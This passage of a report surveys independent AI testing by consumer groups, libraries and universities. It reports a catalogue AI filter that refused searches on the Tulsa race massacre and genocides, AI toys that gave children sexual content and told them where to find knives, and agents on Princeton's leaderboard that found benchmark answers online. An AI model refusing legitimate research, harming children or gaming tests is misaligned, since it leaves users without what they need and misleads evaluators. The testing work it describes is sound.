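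PIRG then tested the suppliers instead of the toys. Landymore's *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* describes how its researchers applied for developer accounts at five AI companies. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked what the researchers planned to build and whether it was for minors. On three of the platforms, the researchers built a chatbot that imitated an AI teddy bear, each in less than 15 minutes. OpenAI told PIRG that it has strict policies for developers and uses automated checks to prevent harm to minors. Those checks might still catch a bad toy after it goes on sale, but the experiment showed how easily a toy maker could get access to a model and build a chatbot with it.

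The Alilo Smart AI Bunny shows that one suspension can achieve little. In December 2025 PIRG published a video of the bunny discussing a sexual subject. Alilo advertised that the toy used an OpenAI model, but OpenAI said it had no direct relationship with the company and had seen no traffic from Alilo's domain. Eleven months later PIRG tested seven AI toys. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that the bunny and a $120 toy panda gave sexually explicit answers and told researchers where to find dangerous items, with the panda listing ten places to look for knives.

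Shops may have more power than model suppliers, because they can refuse to sell a toy whichever model it uses. Ulanoff (2026) reported on 3 December 2026 that Amazon was removing many AI toys and introducing strict controls on new ones. PIRG had published its second round of tests only weeks earlier, but other groups had also been pressing for action. In November 2025, more than 150 experts and organisations backed a warning by Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, against AI toys. The next month, two US senators wrote to six toymakers, including FoloToy (Fairplay, 2026). A ban by one shop has limits because makers can sell directly, as when PIRG bought Kumma from its maker's website.

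### Consumer Reports asks about cars and water beads

Consumer Reports has published at least two smaller trials of chatbots. In one, it asked five chatbots about health and safety at home and compared their answers with its experts' advice. Kraus reports in *Consumer Reports experts put AI chatbots to the test!* that Gemini gave mostly good advice about carbon monoxide alarms but suggested putting one inside an attached garage, where the temperature can damage it. Copilot recommended types of water filter for removing PFAS, a group of long-lasting chemicals, but didn't mention that only some filters of those types remove them.

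The most serious failure was Meta AI's answer to whether children can play with water beads. It said little about the danger beyond briefly mentioning parental supervision. The beads can block a child's airway or bowel if swallowed, and children have died. An answer like this might pass a simple check for false statements because its fault is an omission.

For Consumer Reports' *Can You Use AI to Help You Buy a Car?*, the reporter Keith Barry asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, "What's the most reliable 3-row SUV?" He then asked them to compare their choices with alternatives. The chatbots almost always included the Toyota Grand Highlander Hybrid, which Consumer Reports also considers very reliable. But they also recommended several cars with much weaker records. ChatGPT suggested a 2026 Cadillac that General Motors had stopped selling in the United States in 2025.

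Gemini gave the Lexus GX's Consumer Reports reliability score as a perfect 100, but the real score was 46. It cited an old article about used cars from another website, and also summarised that article incorrectly. ChatGPT took some specifications from a website that presented itself as a church, a pawn shop and a zombie response team, among other things. Barry got better results when he asked for primary sources only.

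Barry's vague question suited his aim of finding out what an ordinary buyer would experience. But he published no scores, and one question with a follow-up is not enough to rank three chatbots. "Most reliable" also has no single correct answer, so a chatbot could disagree with Consumer Reports without being wrong. He compared the chatbots with AskCR, Consumer Reports' own AI product for members, so the organisation has a commercial interest in the result, though inventing a score of 100 is an error regardless of who does the testing.

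### Where consumer groups have an advantage

Consumer groups already have correct answers to test AI products against, which other testers would struggle to produce. Consumer Reports surveys its members about how often their cars break down, Which? advises people in disputes with builders and airlines, and PIRG has decades of experience with toys. A computer scientist could test an AI product on thousands of questions about flight compensation but would need someone like a Which? adviser to write the correct answers. Consumer groups can also tell when an error is likely to cost someone money or hurt a child.

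Consumer groups' tests of physical products may be even more valuable. By using AI toys, PIRG's researchers found that Miko 3 sometimes mistook its own name for *CS:GO*, a shooting game intended for people aged 17 and over, and began talking about the game to a supposed five-year-old. One of the toys also joined a conversation the researchers were having nearby, which showed that it listened all the time. A benchmark of GPT-4o would not have revealed either problem.

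Privacy is harder to test this way. Veltman (2025), in *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI*, reports that Miko told NPR its robot processes images on the device and never sends them elsewhere. A tester could check part of that claim by recording the robot's internet traffic. But playing with a toy doesn't reveal how long its maker keeps a child's voice recordings, or who can listen to them.

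PIRG's researchers also had to imagine how a child would talk. Children mispronounce words, change the subject and repeat questions, which might make a toy's safeguards fail more or less often. Letting children talk to a toy suspected of giving sexual advice would be indefensible, but testers could base their questions on recordings of children playing with safer toys. It would take studies lasting years to find out whether a toy that acts sad when a child leaves affects the child's friendships, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows yet.

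The chatbot tests covered advice, but AI products have also begun to act for buyers. Barry mentions paid services that use AI to negotiate with car dealers by email, though he did not try one. A test of such a service would have to compare the final price with what a person could get alone, and check whether the AI agreed to anything the buyer did not want. Consumer groups could run such a test by giving an AI negotiator to some of the mystery shoppers they already use.

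## What can libraries test?

Libraries have mostly tested AI tools that help readers find books and articles. Software companies sell these tools as additions to the library catalogue, and a library usually tests one when deciding whether to offer it to readers. Librarians found the clearest fault so far in March 2025, when a new research assistant refused to search for "Tulsa race massacre".

### The catalogue that refused to search

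Ex Libris, part of the information company Clarivate, makes two catalogue search systems, Primo and Summon. It added an AI tool called Research Assistant to Primo in September 2024 and to Summon in March 2025. A reader asks a question in ordinary language, and a language model rewrites it as a catalogue search. *Meet your Research Assistant* (Stohn and Bloch, 2024) gives the example of a question about vitamin D deficiency, for which the model wrote eleven versions joined by "OR". The tool searches a central index of publications, picks the five best matches from the top 30, and has the model write an overview from their abstracts.

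Within a week of the Summon launch, librarians reported on a mailing list that searches for "Tulsa race riot" and "Tulsa race massacre" produced only error messages. Both searches refer to the 1921 attack in which a white mob burned Black Wall Street, a prosperous Black district of Tulsa, Oklahoma. Jay Singley, who manages the circulation desk at a public school library in North Carolina, turned the tool on in a test environment hidden from students and tried other sensitive subjects. Singley's *We Couldn't Generate an Answer for your Question* lists 13 more searches that failed in March and April 2025, including "Rwandan genocide", "Armenian genocide", "lynching in the united states", "Gaza war", "january 6" and "covid data".

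Ex Libris replied that the errors came from safeguards "enforced by our AI service provider" and suggested searching for "tulsa black wall street" instead. Librarians asked who the provider was, which other subjects it blocked and whether a library could change the settings. By July they had not received a full answer.

The provider was Microsoft, whose Azure OpenAI service gives Clarivate access to OpenAI's models. *When AI Shadowbans Research* (McKissock, 2025) identifies that service's content filter as the cause. According to Temilib's *Guardrails don't fit with scholarship*, Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, first suspected the language model itself but concluded that the filter was separate from it. A filter designed to catch violent talk can wrongly flag a history question as a threat. *Azure AI Foundry Agent* (JDA, 2026) reports that an engineering firm had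 similar trouble in 2026, when Azure's violence filter blocked factual records of forklift accidents.

The librarian quoted by Temilib tried similar subjects in other products. Search tools from EBSCO and Scite did not block them, nor did ProQuest One Business, another Clarivate product. Microsoft's own Copilot Chat also discussed them. This suggests that the problem was how strictly the filter was set for Research Assistant, and that a research tool does not need such strict settings.

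In September 2025, Clarivate conceded in *Guardrails for Responsible AI* that its filters could be over-sensitive and said it had adjusted them. Searches on genocide and civil rights history now worked, while requests for instructions on building weapons remained blocked. Clarivate did not say how many searches the filter had stopped before or after the change.

### Did the repair work?

Librarians at Winona State University in Minnesota repeated some of the searches on 24 September. The university's *Research Assistant Tool in Primo* shows that "War in Gaza" and "genocide in Palestine" produced summaries, but "Gaza War" and "COVID-19" still produced errors.

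The remaining errors may have come from the tool's minimum question length rather than the filter. The tool's manual, Ex Libris' *Getting Started with Primo Research Assistant*, requires at least two words and ten characters. Shorter questions get the message "We couldn't generate an answer for your question", which gave Singley's post its title. "Gaza War" has eight characters, counting the space, and "COVID-19" is one word of eight characters, so both are too short. "War in Gaza" has eleven characters and meets the minimum.

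This rule would also explain five of Singley's 13 failures: "Gaza war", "lynching", "january 6", "covid" and "COVID-19". It may not have applied at the time, because an earlier version of the Ex Libris manual does not mention it. It cannot explain the failure of "Armenian genocide", and Ex Libris itself attributed the Tulsa errors to safeguards. A few harmless searches of the same length, such as "measles" and "Gaza map", would have shown whether length mattered. Singley listed only failed searches, so the audit cannot show how often sensitive searches failed or which ones worked.

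Singley's searches for most of the directors of *No Other Land*, an Oscar-winning documentary by Palestinian and Israeli filmmakers, also produced the same error. This result is harder to interpret, and Singley wondered whether the filter had blocked the names or the index held nothing about them. Searching the same index without the AI tool would help to answer that.

### Why readers hardly noticed

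The error message didn't indicate that a filter had stopped the search. Singley was almost certain that a student who saw it would switch topics and probably tell nobody. The ordinary catalogue search still found books and articles on these subjects, so a reader who went back to it had little reason to complain.

A library's usage statistics would not have helped much either. Primo can list ordinary searches that returned nothing, but the Ex Libris manual lists no count of unanswered questions for the Research Assistant. Readers can click a thumbs-down button, but few rate anything. During a trial with 18 customers in 2024, Stohn and Bloch recorded 4,997 questions and 615 ratings, about one for every eight questions.

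Searches with the tool were also spread thinly across libraries. Kuchar and Bloch-Winkler (2025), in *Empower your Research and Discovery with Primo and Summon Research Assistant*, report over 90,000 searches a week across more than 600 institutions. That is about 150 a week per institution, so a typical library might go weeks without a search about lynching. Librarians established the pattern by deliberately trying sensitive subjects and comparing results.

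### Does the AI find better sources?

Checking whether an AI tool's five sources are any good takes more work than noticing that a search has failed. Librarians at Washington State University collected 103 searches that had returned nothing in the ordinary catalogue, because these tended to resemble natural questions. Galbreath, England and colleagues (2025) then compared the sources that the AI tool Research Assistant and the conventional search found on the same subjects, in *AI-Infused Discovery Environments*. They judged 46.3 per cent of Research Assistant's sources relevant and 45.6 per cent of the conventional search's.

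That difference is far too small to matter. If the librarians marked five sources per search for each tool, its margin of error would be at least 6 percentage points. But the two tools found mostly different titles, so a reader who used both would find more than with either alone. The original searches had found nothing, so the conventional tool's figure presumably comes from reworded searches. If so, the comparison leaves out the AI tool's main attraction, that readers don't have to reword their searches.

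The librarians also found that the overviews were mostly helpful but sometimes misrepresented how a source related to the topic. They concluded that the tool was neither a clear improvement nor a step back and planned to watch people use it before deciding what to do.

Librarians at the University of California San Diego tested the Primo AI Research Assistant with a year of questions that students on undergraduate writing courses had sent to the library. They put each question to the tool five times, because its answers varied, and marked its sources from 0 to 3 on three criteria (Goldman, Turnbow and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing the Quality of the Primo AI Research Assistant*).

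| Criterion | What earned 3 points | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | All five sources address the topic | 1.65 |
| Type of information | The sources together provide data, argument and background | 2.7 |
| Ease of access | Every relevant source has a direct link to the full text | 2.15 |

Overall, 55 per cent of the results passed, and the librarians advised against turning the tool on for this kind of assignment. They found it hard to apply the marking scheme consistently. They also did not report the number of questions, so readers cannot calculate a margin of error.

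The two universities may have seen much the same quality. San Diego's average relevance score of 1.65 falls between the score for two relevant sources and the score for three or four, and Washington State's 46.3 per cent is a little over two in five. San Diego's librarians judged the tool against their own standard, while Washington State's compared it with the ordinary search, which did no better.

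In *Comparing Primo Research Assistant to Other Academic AI Search Tools* (2025), John Wenzler of California State University, East Bay, gave the tools 11 real questions from students and scored the results on relevance, quality, credibility and date. Claude averaged 17.2 points, Consensus 16.7, Elicit 16.0 and Research Assistant 15.5. If the gap between two tools typically varied by about 3 points from one question to the next, the margin of error for the average gap would be 1.8 points, slightly more than the 1.7 points between Claude and Research Assistant.

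### What readers want and what librarians notice

Some library tests have asked people about a tool instead of scoring its answers. KU Leuven and its partner colleges in Belgium opened Research Assistant to everyone from February to May 2025. *Experiences with the Primo Research Assistant @ KU Leuven Association* (Janssen and Kerstens, 2025) reports 6,798 sessions and 104 survey replies. Of those who replied, 49 per cent found the information they needed and another 39 per cent partly did.

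Students liked the tool most and librarians least. Library staff accounted for 7 per cent of the sessions but 35 per cent of the survey replies, so the survey probably understates how much other people liked the tool. But satisfaction is weak evidence of quality, because readers cannot tell whether an overview describes an article correctly unless they open the article, and the usage records showed little deeper use of the sources.

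The librarians may have been harsher because they knew what was missing. In October 2024 CARLI, a consortium of academic libraries in Illinois, held a webinar on the tool. There, Belongea (2024), in *Primo VE Research Assistant*, explained that the tool left out news, local collections and everything from several large providers, including Elsevier, JSTOR and the American Psychological Association. A psychology student would see five "relevant" sources without knowing that much of the field's literature had been left out. CARLI's summary, *Primo VE Research Assistant*, warns that readers could not see these limits and that the tool offered them sources they could not open. Most of the 26 participants who answered a survey thought the tool was not ready. This expert review produced no scores, but it found gaps that rating the five sources for relevance would have missed.

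Four reference librarians in Berlin listed what readers ask them, then tried those requests on the Primo Research Assistant. *Does the Primo Research Assistant meet the information needs of a university library?* (Zech, 2025) reports that the tool could introduce a topic but not reliably find a particular book or author. It also had no information about opening hours or how to connect from home. The librarians still thought it better than having readers take library questions to ChatGPT, which they did not test.

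The Swiss Library Service Platform (SLSP), which runs a shared catalogue for academic libraries, compared two AI search tools in Primo, Research Assistant and Ask Anything, with each other and with Primo's basic search. It judged them on bias, authority, currency, relevance and availability. According to ELUNA's *Search Wars* (2026), Ask Anything may be better for finding different types of material and Research Assistant for recent sources. The published summary gives no scores, so other libraries cannot tell how large these differences were. In *The Pearl in the Shell*, Watkins (2026) lists biased question wording as one of the issues the test raised and argues that libraries need to repeat such tests as the tools change.

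### What libraries have to work with

A library can check an AI tool's answers against its own catalogue, which few other testers could do as cheaply. It can choose 100 titles that it knows are in the index, ask the tool for each one and count how many the tool finds. It can also check whether a reference exists, whether the author and date are right and whether the library's readers can open the article.

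Libraries also have records of what people ask. The students who wrote to Wenzler's library made spelling mistakes, asked for "8 sources related to cancel culture" and complained that their searches found nothing. A researcher inventing questions would probably write tidier ones. Libraries would need to remove personal details before sharing these records, since a question about postpartum depression or immigration can reveal a lot about the person asking.

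As customers of the software company, libraries have more access than their readers do. They can turn on a new tool in a hidden test environment, examine usage statistics and change some settings. Their access is still close to product-level, because they cannot inspect the model or switch off the content filter.

Libraries in a consortium can share the work. The ten campuses of the University of California use one catalogue system, as do the libraries in SLSP. If 20 libraries each contributed 30 questions and marked the answers with the same scheme, they would have 600 questions, more than enough to settle differences that Wenzler's 11 questions could not. So far, libraries have tended to design their own schemes, but two librarians have published methods that others could adopt. *Making sense of AI Search tools* (Montagu, 2025) adapts an openly licensed marking guide for library staff and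 university users. Tay's *Testing AI Academic Search Engines* lists questions that librarians can answer from a product's documentation or by trying it out.

### Can buyers force a repair?

Research Assistant stays off until a library turns it on, and CARLI reminded its members that they could refuse it and keep asking for changes. Libraries can also try rival products before paying. Singapore Management University tried AI additions to the databases Scopus and Clarivate's Web of Science for a month and subscribed only to the one for Scopus (Wang and Tay, 2025, *Scopus AI is now available!*). CARL (2026), the Canadian research libraries' association, reports that such trials are becoming more common in research libraries, particularly with Scite and Consensus.

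Refusing Research Assistant puts less pressure on Clarivate because, according to Zech, the tool is free for libraries that already have Primo. Clarivate earns its money from the contract for the whole catalogue system, and few libraries would replace that system over one feature. The Scholarly Kitchen (2025), a blog about academic publishing, argues that libraries have already given such companies control of their catalogues.

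Ex Libris fixed some of the problems librarians complained about. At the time of the Illinois webinar, libraries could not stop the tool from offering sources their readers could not open. In May 2025 the company added an option to show only sources available online, though CARLI was probably not the only customer that had asked for it.

The content filter took longer to fix. The first reports appeared in March, and four months later the mailing list had still not received a full explanation. Singley and Tay published their criticisms on 21 and 28 July, and by 8 September McKissock had reported that Clarivate had changed the settings. The timing does not prove that publicity caused the change, but the change came shortly after the public posts, and months of requests from paying customers had produced little.

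### Testing in smaller languages

Many libraries serve readers whose languages get little attention from AI companies. When Cardiff University tried Research Assistant, staff were surprised that it answered a question in Welsh, and "in good Welsh too", as Stohn and Bloch quote them. The colleges around Leuven, which use many publications in local languages, valued multilingual search far more than the university did. Neither trial measured whether the answers were as accurate as those in English.

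National libraries are well placed to build such a test. Those in Norway and Sweden, for example, collect their countries' publications by law and have laboratories that train language models on them. Their staff could write questions from local newspapers or regional histories that have never been online, which developers are unlikely to have used as training data. Native speakers would write the questions from scratch, because a translated English benchmark would mostly test knowledge of the English-speaking world. The library would publish a few examples and keep the rest private. It could then put the same questions to each new model and compare the results with those from an equally hard English set.

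A test set of this kind would also let libraries test products they don't buy. A student who gets a poor answer from Research Assistant can switch to ChatGPT, but most library tests leave out general-purpose assistants. Wenzler's comparison, which included Claude, is an exception.

### Little publication and close ties to vendors

Library tests are often hard for outsiders to check. San Diego's results and Wenzler's are available as slides, and CARLI did not record its webinar, so that people would speak freely. Such limited records are enough for a library that only has to decide whether to turn on a tool, but the next library has to start again. The results also go out of date. Winona State's librarians listed the model behind the tool as GPT-4o mini, but the newer manual names GPT-4.1 mini and no longer lists the American Psychological Association as an excluded provider.

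Some of the people who test Clarivate's products also advise the company. *GenAI at Clarivate* (Ben Porat, 2024) lists Aaron Tay and Andreas Kirstein, the chief executive of SLSP, among the members of the company's AI advisory council. SLSP had also taken part in the early trial of Clarivate's Research Assistant. Advisers may learn how a product works and get faults fixed sooner, but they may also hesitate to embarrass the company or have to keep what it tells them confidential.

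Tay sat on the council but still criticised the filter in public, and his library chose Scopus AI over Clarivate's product. Leo Lo, then president-elect of the Association of College and Research Libraries, was also on the council, yet the association's blog published Singley's audit. SLSP could show the same independence by publishing its questions and scores and disclosing its ties to Clarivate.

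## What can universities measure that other testers rarely do?

Broadcasters, consumer groups and libraries mostly grade an AI's answers. University researchers can also measure what people do with those answers, because they can recruit volunteers, compare them with a control group and get approval from an ethics committee. Other university teams keep public scores of AI agents and AI companies, or check the quality of the tests themselves.

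### A trial of chatbots as medical advisers

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial led by the University of Oxford in which 1,298 adults in the UK had to decide what to do about an imaginary illness. Three doctors wrote ten cases, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and revised each one until they agreed on the right response, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

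The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three used a chatbot running GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, without knowing which. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the NHS's. Each group produced 600 responses, in which participants chose one of five courses of action and named the conditions they had considered.

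When given the full cases directly, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time and chose the right action 56.3 per cent of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2 per cent. The control group did about as well on the action, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If a third of the chatbot users named one, for example, about 47 per cent of the control group would have done so.

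The saved conversations show where people lost the benefit of the models' knowledge. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 per cent of conversations, partly because people left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message was incomplete, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. Many people then failed to pick the right suggestion. The chatbots offered 2.2 possible conditions on average, and only about a third of these were correct.

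Some of the bad advice was the chatbots' own fault. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. A chatbot told one of them to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Bean, Payne and colleagues also tried two cheaper tests to see whether they would have predicted these results. One used 236 medical licensing exam questions about the same conditions. Models sometimes scored above 80 per cent on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20 per cent of the people using them got the matching case right. In the other, a language model played the patient. These simulated patients did better than real people and behaved much more like one another. Their success at naming conditions in a given case was unrelated to how well people did on it.

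People paid £2.25 to pretend to be ill may try less hard than people in pain, but this is unlikely to explain why the chatbots failed to help, because the control group was pretending too. Comparing people with the models working alone is harder. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, and people named 1.33 conditions on average. If the models gave longer lists, they had more chances to be right, which would account for part of the gap between their scores and people's.

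### A test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health advice service within ChatGPT, on 7 January 2026. Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York published a test of it on 23 February, NDTV reported. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested the service on 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 variations, for a total of 960 answers. Physicians set the urgency of each case using 56 guidelines from medical societies, according to Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026).

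ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than the patient needed in 52 per cent of the emergencies, according to the paper's abstract, which the University of Nebraska Medical Center reprinted. It recognised classic emergencies such as strokes, but missed cases of impending respiratory failure and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. DHInsights (2026) reports that in one case its explanation described the danger to the patient's breathing, but it still advised waiting.

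When a case was changed to play down the symptoms, the odds of ChatGPT giving less urgent advice were 11.7 times as high, according to epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026). At that ratio, a 10 per cent chance would become about 57 per cent. The patient's race and gender made no significant difference.

The abstract also gives figures of 35 per cent for non-urgent cases and 48 per cent for emergencies. These are almost certainly the shares that ChatGPT Health got right, although epocrates presents them as error rates. The service missed 52 per cent of emergencies, which leaves 48 per cent, and DHInsights reports that it sent about 65 per cent of non-urgent cases to a doctor, which leaves about 35 per cent.

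The 52 per cent figure is less precise than 960 answers might suggest, because 16 versions of one case provide less information than 16 different patients. The researchers also typed in the cases themselves. Members of the public would probably leave out symptoms, as they did in the Oxford trial, but they might also answer follow-up questions. The figure also doesn't show that people would be safer without the service, since the Oxford control group tended to underestimate how serious a case was too. Sumant Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, who reviewed both studies, argues in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* that the real test of such products will be real-world triage, where clinicians still have the advantage.

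### Princeton's leaderboard for AI agents

Medical trials like these measure a product once. Princeton University set up the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) to compare many AI agents on the same tests and publish the scores. An agent is a model plus the software that lets it browse websites or run programs, and both affect its score.

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) describe a first round of 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks. The round cost about $40,000, or less than $2 a run on average, and OpenAI supplied some of the credits. Costs varied widely, and the team skipped one combination of model and benchmark because it would have cost about $20,000.

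HAL reports what each agent spent as well as how often it succeeded. These pairs come from Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, and the costs are for a full run of the benchmark:

| Benchmark | Task | Cheaper agent | More expensive agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online Mind2Web | Use live websites | GPT-5: 42.3%, $171 | Claude Sonnet 4: 40.0%, $1,577 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fix faults in real software | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 72.0%, $464 | Claude Opus 4.1: 68.0%, $1,351 |
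| TAU-bench Airline | Serve airline customers | o4-mini: 56.0%, $11 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 56.0%, $42 |
| SciCode | Write scientific programs | o4-mini: 9.2%, $1.74 | o3: 9.2%, $111 |

In each pair, the more expensive agent cost about 3 to 64 times as much but did no better. A buyer who saw only accuracy scores would miss this difference in cost. In 21 of 36 comparisons, a higher reasoning setting gave the same or lower accuracy.

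The team also used a language model to search the agents' logs, and checked a sample of what it flagged. In eight cases an agent had found the benchmark's answers online. Some agents booked flights with the wrong credit card, which scores zero, the same as declining to answer, though a customer would care much more about it. In the logs, the team also found a mistake in the testing. It had already paid to run a ready-made agent for the airline benchmark that came with some of the test questions as worked examples.

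HAL's website now lists 26,597 runs. One benchmark, CORE-Bench Hard, tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published research. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 51.1 per cent on it using Princeton's own agent software. The newer Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8 per cent using Anthropic's Claude Code. Its score rose to 95.5 per cent after people corrected errors in the automatic marking, and Princeton has declared the benchmark solved.

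The team has since stopped adding new models to concentrate on reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), by Princeton researchers, defines 12 measures of reliability. To measure one of these, consistency, the researchers run each task several times and calculate (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of successes. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds eight times out of ten scores only 0.36. Across 15 models released over 24 months, reliability improved much less than accuracy. The researchers leave safety out of the overall reliability score because an average can hide a rare disaster. For the same reason, Which? has a separate rule for products that fail its safety tests.

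### Stanford's index of what companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, scores companies instead of their products. It has 100 indicators, such as whether a company discloses its sources of training data, the energy it used, and its policy on legal action against researchers who test its models in good faith. The team asks each company for a report, gathers the information itself if the company doesn't send one, and discusses the findings with the company. The third edition took the team a year, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). AI agents helped the team find information, but people still had to check everything the agents found.

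In 2025, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* gave 13 companies an average score of 40 out of 100, compared with averages of 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM got 95, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each got 14. The fall since 2024 is hard to interpret because the team scored different companies, changed the indicators and set stricter standards for several of them.

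Some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed the energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. The companies' ranking also changed, which is less likely to result from a stricter standard. Of the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023, but last and second to last in 2025.

The index measures disclosure, so a company can earn a point by publishing an embarrassing figure. It is still useful to other testers. For example, no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the benchmarks it used, so readers of a developer's benchmark scores have little way of knowing whether the model had already seen the questions.

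### Are the benchmarks any good?

A benchmark that doesn't measure what it is supposed to measure lacks construct validity, which is a deeper fault than leaked questions. In *Measuring what Matters*, a review led by the Oxford Internet Institute, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence of construct validity in papers from leading AI conferences. They narrowed 46,114 papers to 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models, and 29 specialists then examined those.

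About 78 per cent of the papers defined what they were testing, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and about a third of the papers gave a human baseline. Only 16 per cent used margins of error or statistical tests to compare models, so readers of the other papers could not easily tell whether one model was better than another or had scored higher by chance.

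Tests that reuse questions written for people can miss some of a model's weaknesses. AIME is an American mathematics exam that students take without calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with. A model that does well on AIME may still make mistakes with larger numbers.

Two specialists separately examined 46 of the papers in the review, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.524 out of a possible 1. Figures that depend on judgement, such as the share of contested definitions, are therefore rather uncertain. Specialists should find it easier to agree on whether a paper includes a statistical test.

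Andrew Bean led both this review and the medical trial, and the trial shows how poor validity can matter in practice. A licensing exam measures medical knowledge, so a developer that uses the score as evidence that its chatbot can safely advise patients assumes that patients will describe their symptoms fully and follow the right suggestion.

### Asking the original researchers to mark the work

Validity is even harder to establish when a task has no correct answer. Developers say that AI agents will increasingly do AI research, but most tests of this require an agent to raise its score on a fixed metric. These tests don't measure whether the agent can choose a good question or notice that an idea has failed. A few developers have instead submitted AI-written papers to conferences. But they can submit many papers and mention only the ones accepted, and the reviewers are unreliable. When the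 AI conference NeurIPS sent the same papers to two separate committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried a third method. They took the main research questions from two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. They used unpublished papers so that the agents could not look up the findings. One question was whether researchers can control a language model's personality by adjusting its internal settings. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional computing credit. The researchers who wrote the original papers then marked the results as they would a conference submission.

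They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had read the literature, repaired computing faults and run hundreds of experiments. They had begun with ideas like the authors' own, but abandoned them after small, weak experiments. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents mostly added caveats instead of rethinking the work. Both agents finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

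The markers knew that an AI had written the papers, had their own answers to the questions, and were coauthors of the study. Some of the team were also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. Kirgis and colleagues disclose all this and have published the reviews, though they could not release one agent's paper because it covered work that was still private.

They also asked 12 collaborators for predictions beforehand, which makes it harder to claim that the result was obvious. The typical forecast gave the agents a 30 per cent chance of writing an acceptable paper. Of the 11 who predicted how the engineering would go, nine wrongly expected errors that the agents could not fix.

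### What universities bring to testing

An ethics committee at the Oxford Internet Institute approved the medical trial, and every participant gave informed consent. Other testers can ask people to try a chatbot, but few have a standing committee to decide whether a test might harm participants. Such a committee would be particularly useful for studying how children use AI toys, which consumer groups have so far tested only with adults.

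The trial paid its 1,298 participants £2.25 each, only about £2,900 in total. The researchers' and doctors' time must have cost far more, but a university already employs many of the specialists it needs. Mount Sinai's test covered 21 fields of medicine, and it took specialists in vehicle emissions at West Virginia University to make the measurements that exposed Volkswagen.

Peer review gives outsiders a chance to object. The journal that published the ChatGPT Health test also released a *Peer Review File*. One reviewer found the design and analysis "rigorous and well documented", but suggested that the model's poor results on emergencies probably reflected its training data. That would help explain the fault but wouldn't make it less dangerous. Reviewers' objections can be useful even though, as the NeurIPS experiment shows, reviewers often disagree about which papers deserve publication.

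Published data lets others examine a study in more depth than its reviewers did. Bean, Payne and colleagues released the conversations from their study, so another team could look for questions that the chatbots should have asked. HAL encrypts the logs it publishes to keep automated programs from collecting them as training data, and gives researchers a way to decrypt them.

### Slow papers and short projects

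The Oxford researchers finished collecting data on 14 October 2024, and the results appeared in a journal on 9 February 2026, almost 16 months later. By then OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model. Bean, Payne and colleagues say that newer models would probably do better on medical exams but that nobody knows whether this would help the people using them. This uncertainty is a reason to repeat the trial rather than assume the result still holds.

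A journal paper need not take so long. Mount Sinai's came out 47 days after ChatGPT Health, partly because the study had no participants to recruit. Researchers can also publish a draft before peer review, as Kapoor and colleagues did with *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* in October 2025. The peer-reviewed version followed in 2026. Readers of a draft get the results sooner but have to judge the method themselves.

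Keeping a test going is harder than publishing it quickly. The ChatGPT Health paper's second author was a student, according to Mount Sinai, and students leave when they graduate. Kevin Klyman, one of the leaders of the transparency index, began working at Google in October 2025. The scores were already final, and a colleague reviewed his contributions, but the team will have to produce the next edition without him.

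Academic careers also depend more on new findings than on repeated measurements. In October 2025 the Princeton team planned to keep HAL up to date with new models for two years, but it later paused the updates. Studying reliability was probably a better use of the researchers' time, since they learn little from another high score on a solved benchmark. But someone choosing an agent today will find Claude Opus 4.5 at the top of one of HAL's lists, and Anthropic has released several newer models. HAL's software is open source, so another institution could run the tests if it could pay for them.

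Improving a test can also weaken comparisons with earlier results. The transparency index's new indicators suit the industry of 2025 better, but they make it hard to tell how much disclosure has fallen since 2024. Scoring a core set of unchanged indicators separately would solve this.

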